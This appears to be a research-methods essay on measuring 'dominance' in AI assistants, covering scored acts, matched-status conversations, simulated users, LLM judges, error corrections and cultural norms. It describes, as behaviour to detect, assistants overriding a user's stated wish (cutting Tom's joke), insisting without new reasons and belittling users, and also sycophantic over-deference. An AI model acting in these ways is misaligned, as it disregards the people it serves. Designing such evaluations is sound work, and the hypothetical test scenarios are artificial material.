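To test an assistant for dominance, researchers could have it help people with ordinary tasks and record what it does when they don't want to follow its advice. Ordinary tasks also look less like a test to the model. Suppose Tom asks for help with a speech for his sister's wedding. He wants to keep a joke about her dog, but the assistant would cut it.

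### Scoring separate acts

Researchers should count specific acts before they calculate any total. These four are good candidates:

| Act | Example | Count it as a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a stated wish | Tom asks to keep the joke, and the next draft leaves it out | Replies after the user has stated a wish |
| Belittling | "Most adults can tell when a joke isn't funny." | All replies |
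| Insisting without new reasons | Tom says no, and the assistant repeats that the joke should go | Replies to an objection |
| Seizing the topic | Tom asks how long to speak, and the assistant turns to his nerves | Replies to a specific question |

The last column matters because some users object far more often than others, which gives the model more chances to insist.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) criticises tests of sycophancy for reporting a single number, which pools distinct behaviours, so users can't tell from it which answers to trust. A single dominance score would have the same fault, so researchers who still want a total should publish the weight they give to each act.

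The coding schemes for human talk can help with marking each turn, but coders also need to know what the user asked for.

### Matched conversations

Each conversation needs a second version in which only the user's apparent status differs. The user might say he drives a bus in one version and is a surgeon in the other. If the bus driver also made more spelling mistakes, nobody could tell which difference had changed the replies. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) finds a similar problem in SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark that varied the timing and the strength of a user's pushback at the same time.

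Even a single phrase can signal more than status, since a user who mentions being a surgeon is probably also richer than one who mentions driving a bus. Researchers should therefore use several cues, such as an apology for asking a silly question or a claim to have given many speeches. Such brief remarks also avoid the caricatures that made the audit that used invented biographies hard to interpret.

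A third version should contain a remark unrelated to status, such as that Tom lives near a park. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, used this kind of control when they tested models that choose the better of two answers. They added notes about an answer's supposed author. In the specialised judging models they studied, notes such as "refugee" changed no more verdicts than the neutral note "software engineer". Without the control, they might have mistaken the effect of adding any note for prejudice.

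The twins stop matching once the assistant has replied, because Tom is then reacting to different replies. Researchers can solve this by fixing the earlier conversation, including the assistant's replies, and scoring only the assistant's next reply. Some conversations should still run freely, since dominance may build up over several turns.

### Cases where firmness is right

A test with only harmless disputes would give the best score to a model that always gives in. Half of the cases should therefore require the assistant to hold its ground, for example when a father wants to double his child's dose of a medicine. With 50 cases of each kind, a model that always gives in and one that never does would each handle half of the cases correctly.

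The test needs to score manner separately in both kinds of case. An assistant that refuses to approve the dose and explains why is doing its job, but if it adds that any competent parent would know this, the remark still counts as belittling.

Results on sycophancy suggest that developers could easily correct one fault in a model and cause the opposite one. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested simple ways to make models defer less to users. The models also became less willing to accept what a reliable source said, and in the most advanced models the two declines correlated at 0.87. Training a model to insist less could similarly make it give fewer necessary warnings, and researchers would notice this only if they counted those warnings as well as the model's insistence.

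The test should also allow replies long enough for the assistant to give its reasoning. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models couldn't finish their reasoning, giving in to a wrong user and correcting their own mistakes looked like a single tendency to change the answer. With more room, the two could be distinguished, and self-correction was the larger effect. In a test of dominance, a strict length limit could cut off an assistant's reasons and make a well-argued objection look like insistence.

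### A user who resists

If Tom accepts the first suggestion, the assistant has no chance to override him. He should refuse to cut the joke, refuse again, give a reason ("She loves that dog"), and later ask about something else. A conversation of ten or more turns would show whether the assistant brings up the joke again.

Having another language model play Tom would be cheaper than recruiting people, but simulated users tend to be too agreeable. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators deal with the same customer service agent. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns as a customer, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29%. People wrote things like "This is ridiculous", whereas simulators usually tried another approach. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with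 real customers and in almost 78% with some simulators.

If simulated users object less often than real ones, a test could miss most of an assistant's dominant behavior. Suppose an assistant repeats its advice after 30% of objections. If real users object in 20 of 100 conversations and simulated users in five, researchers would expect six cases of repeated advice with real users but only one or two with simulated ones. Dividing by the number of objections corrects for this only partly, because the simulated objections are probably milder too.

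Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the cause inside the models. They extracted a "user" direction, much like a persona vector, by contrasting a model's descriptions of the same conversations from the user's side and from the assistant's. Most assistant-like traits, such as being cooperative, pointed the opposite way. Steering Qwen 3.5 9B along the user direction made its messages shorter and more casual.

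However, steering didn't produce realistic users. In a tutoring task, real students expressed doubt in 34% of their messages, while the strongly steered model did so in 57%. Strong steering also blurred the differences between user profiles. Without steering, the model's activity moved away from the user direction as conversations went on. These last two findings are a particular problem for a dominance test, which needs users who differ from one another and keep resisting for many turns.

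Asking a simulator to behave more like a person may not be enough either. When Zhou's team gave a simulator instructions based on their own findings, some features improved, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

A better option is to have people write Tom's objections in advance and use a simple rule to pick the next one. If the assistant mentions the joke again, Tom refuses again, and otherwise he moves on. Real users should then complete a smaller set of the same tasks. Zhou and colleagues recommend including both easy and hard tasks in such a set and reporting whether the ranking of the systems stays the same.

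### Model versions and a human baseline

To find out where dominance comes from, researchers should give the same test to the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning and the final assistant. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) runs the same sycophancy benchmarks on a model at different stages of training. The base model would have to continue a written transcript of Tom's conversation. The other two versions should continue the same transcript, as well as take the test as a chat, so that all three can be compared in the same format.

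The researchers also need people in the assistant's role, such as writing tutors who answer Tom's messages by text under the same instructions. If the tutors override a stated wish in 4% of the cases where they could, and the model does so in 2%, the model isn't unusually dominant, though users may still dislike being overridden.

Giving people and models the same tasks can also show whether models are too tentative rather than too dominant. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) did this and found that models may overuse hedging and indirect wording, even when their feedback is positive. Raters shouldn't be told which replies came from people, although they may recognize a model by its style.

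### Automatic scoring

Researchers who want an LLM judge could try the circumplex scorer from *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines*. Its developers compared several models' scores with the median ratings that three people with a background in psychology gave to 109 German messages from patients and doctors. The raters agreed moderately well (an intraclass correlation of 0.60 for dominance and 0.58 for warmth, where 1 is perfect agreement).

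The table shows how often three of the models matched the median rating exactly, and how often they came within one point of it. Each figure comes from whichever of two prompts worked better.

| Model | Dominance: exact | Dominance: within one | Warmth: exact | Warmth: within one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30% | 73% | 23% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10% | 33% | 29% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 25% | 32% | 69% |

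On a scale from 0 to 10, random guesses would land within one point about a quarter of the time, so GPT-4.1 did no better than chance on dominance. The developers still chose GPT-4.1 mini for their study with users, where it had to track both qualities. A longer prompt reduced Llama's exact matches on dominance from 30% to 13%. These figures understate how well a judge performs if it always scores two points too high but ranks messages correctly, and newer models may do better.

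Newer judges are less prone to some of the best-known faults. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of two answers and counted how many more verdicts changed than would have changed without the swap. The increase was 37 and 21 in 100 for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 in 100 for five judges from 2026. But an emotional tone still swayed the newer judges, and they turned against the better answer when it contained padding or an invented citation.

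Tone is difficult because a judge of dominance has to take it into account. A cheerful sentence should affect the warmth score, but it shouldn't keep the judge from noticing that Tom's joke is gone from the draft. Lukassen and colleagues also warn that their results may not carry over to judging how people perceive a reply, where there is no correct answer to compare with.

Some judges may also be biased towards dominance itself. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists "assertiveness", a preference for confident answers over hedged ones, among its biases. The effect of length varies between judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Llama favoured longer answers, Claude favoured shorter ones, and length had little effect on GPT-4o. Researchers should therefore test the judge they plan to use by adding padding to some replies and checking whether the scores change.

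Model judges seem to struggle most with broad questions. When Contreras compared people's and judges' ratings of single replies, the correlation was only 0.14 for deference but 0.60 for caution. The three judges, all recent models, also agreed poorly with one another about deference (0.32). Raters can recognize caution by visible signs such as a refusal, but to rate deference they have to judge what the user wanted.

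LLM judges do better in some other studies. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated conversations that tested people's skill at resolving conflicts and managing projects. The experts agreed moderately with one another (kappa of 0.45 to 0.64), and an LLM judge agreed with them about as well. In *PsychAdapter*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also matched experts, but the texts were written to show extreme personality traits, which are easier to recognise than a slightly bossy reply.

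A judge will probably be more reliable if researchers ask about one act at a time. "Did the new draft remove something the user had asked to keep?" has a fairly clear answer, unlike "How dominant is this reply?" Judges often share weaknesses, so a second judge isn't an independent check. Lukassen's team found that the prompts that changed LLM judges' verdicts also tended to change those of the specialised judging models.

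### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Even a good judge can be badly wrong about rare behaviour. Suppose 2% of an assistant's replies are condescending. The judge catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the others (its specificity), so it wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies. The share it flags is

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.018 + 0.049 = 0.067

The judge flags 6.7% of replies, more than three times the true rate, and only about 27% of its flags (0.018 / 0.067) are right. Reporting its accuracy would hide this, because a judge that never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time.

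Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, which is the true rate.

The correction is exact only if researchers know the judge's error rates, which they have to estimate from replies that people have labelled. Labelling 200 harmless replies would leave a 95% interval from 0 to more than 5%, according to Lee and colleagues' uncertainty formula. When labels are scarce, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) suggests limiting the error rates to a plausible range, which makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased.

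For rare behaviour, it is more efficient to have people check the flags. Out of 4,000 replies, the judge would flag 268, and readers would find that 72 of these were really condescending. They should also read a random 500 of the 3,732 unflagged replies, where they would expect to find about one missed case. The estimated rate is then

72 / 4,000 + (3,732 / 4,000) × (1 / 500) ≈ 0.02

The margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points. Using the same 768 readings to estimate the judge's specificity would give a margin of about 2 points. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) validates a judge in a similar way, by oversampling rare categories and then reweighting the results to correct for this.

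A judge may also make errors at different rates for the groups being compared. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for another's. Applying the same correction to both models can make the worse one look better.

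The same could happen with two groups of users. Suppose 2% of replies to both surgeons and bus drivers are condescending, but the judge sometimes mistakes plain language for condescension, so it wrongly flags 7% of harmless replies to bus drivers and 5% of those to surgeons. It would then flag 8.66% of all replies to bus drivers. Applying the surgeons' correction would give a rate of 4.3%, more than double the true one, and the assistant would seem more condescending to bus drivers than to surgeons. People therefore need to label replies to each group separately, so that each group has its own correction.

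### How many replies are enough?

Now suppose the true rates do differ, with 2% of replies to surgeons and 4% of replies to bus drivers being condescending. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

replies per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The result depends on who does the scoring.

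| Scoring method | Rates compared | Replies per group |
|---|---|---|
| People read every reply | 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| A judge flags replies and people check every flag | 1.8% and 3.6% | 1,270 |
| A judge works alone | 6.7% and 8.4% | 3,780 |

Using the judge alone requires three times as many replies because its false alarms add noise and narrow the relative gap between the groups. If people check the flagged replies, they have to read only about 190 across both groups, plus a sample of unflagged replies to confirm that the judge misses equally few cases in each group.

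Replies from the same conversation tend to resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of replies from separate conversations. With ten scored replies per conversation and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the required number of replies grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The middle option would then need about 2,400 replies per group, or 240 conversations. A study of a few dozen conversations could detect a very rude model but would probably miss a difference like this one.

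### Cultural differences and the choice of raters

What counts as bossy depends on where people live. *Taarof*, a Persian system of ritual politeness, often requires people to insist. If a taxi driver says "Be my guest this time", the passenger should insist on paying. By the table of acts above, this would count as insisting without new reasons, but in Iran it would be rude not to insist.

Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, tested models in 450 role-played scenes of this sort. A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite, but where *taarof* was appropriate, only 41.7% of the replies followed Persian custom. Among human participants, native Persian speakers gave the expected kind of reply 82% of the time, heritage speakers 60%, and non-Iranians 42%.

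GPT-4 could still judge these scenes well when the researchers told it what custom required, agreeing with people on 94% of 50 replies. A test of dominance for several countries should therefore describe local customs in the judge's rubric, and people who know those customs should write the descriptions. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025) offers a way to collect this information by showing people five replies with the same content in different styles and asking which best suits the culture they grew up in.

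Raters within one country disagree too. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, found that ratings of how polite an email sounded differed by age, gender and education. GPT-5.2's ratings matched those of people over 50 least closely. The researchers then collected more human ratings from the groups where they expected the model to be most wrong. For people over 50, this reduced the average error to 11.2 percentage points, from 13.6 when raters were chosen at random.

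*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that experts rated empathy more consistently than crowdworkers or language models did, so trained raters could decide whether an act took place, such as whether the assistant gave a new reason. Ordinary users like Tom should decide whether a remark felt belittling, since condescension depends on how the listener takes it.

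Learning that Tom drives a bus might influence the raters. One solution is to tell only some of them his job and compare the two groups' ratings.

Researchers should report the results for each group of raters instead of averaging them. If raters in their twenties find 1% of replies belittling and those over fifty find 4%, an average of 2.5% describes neither group's experience.
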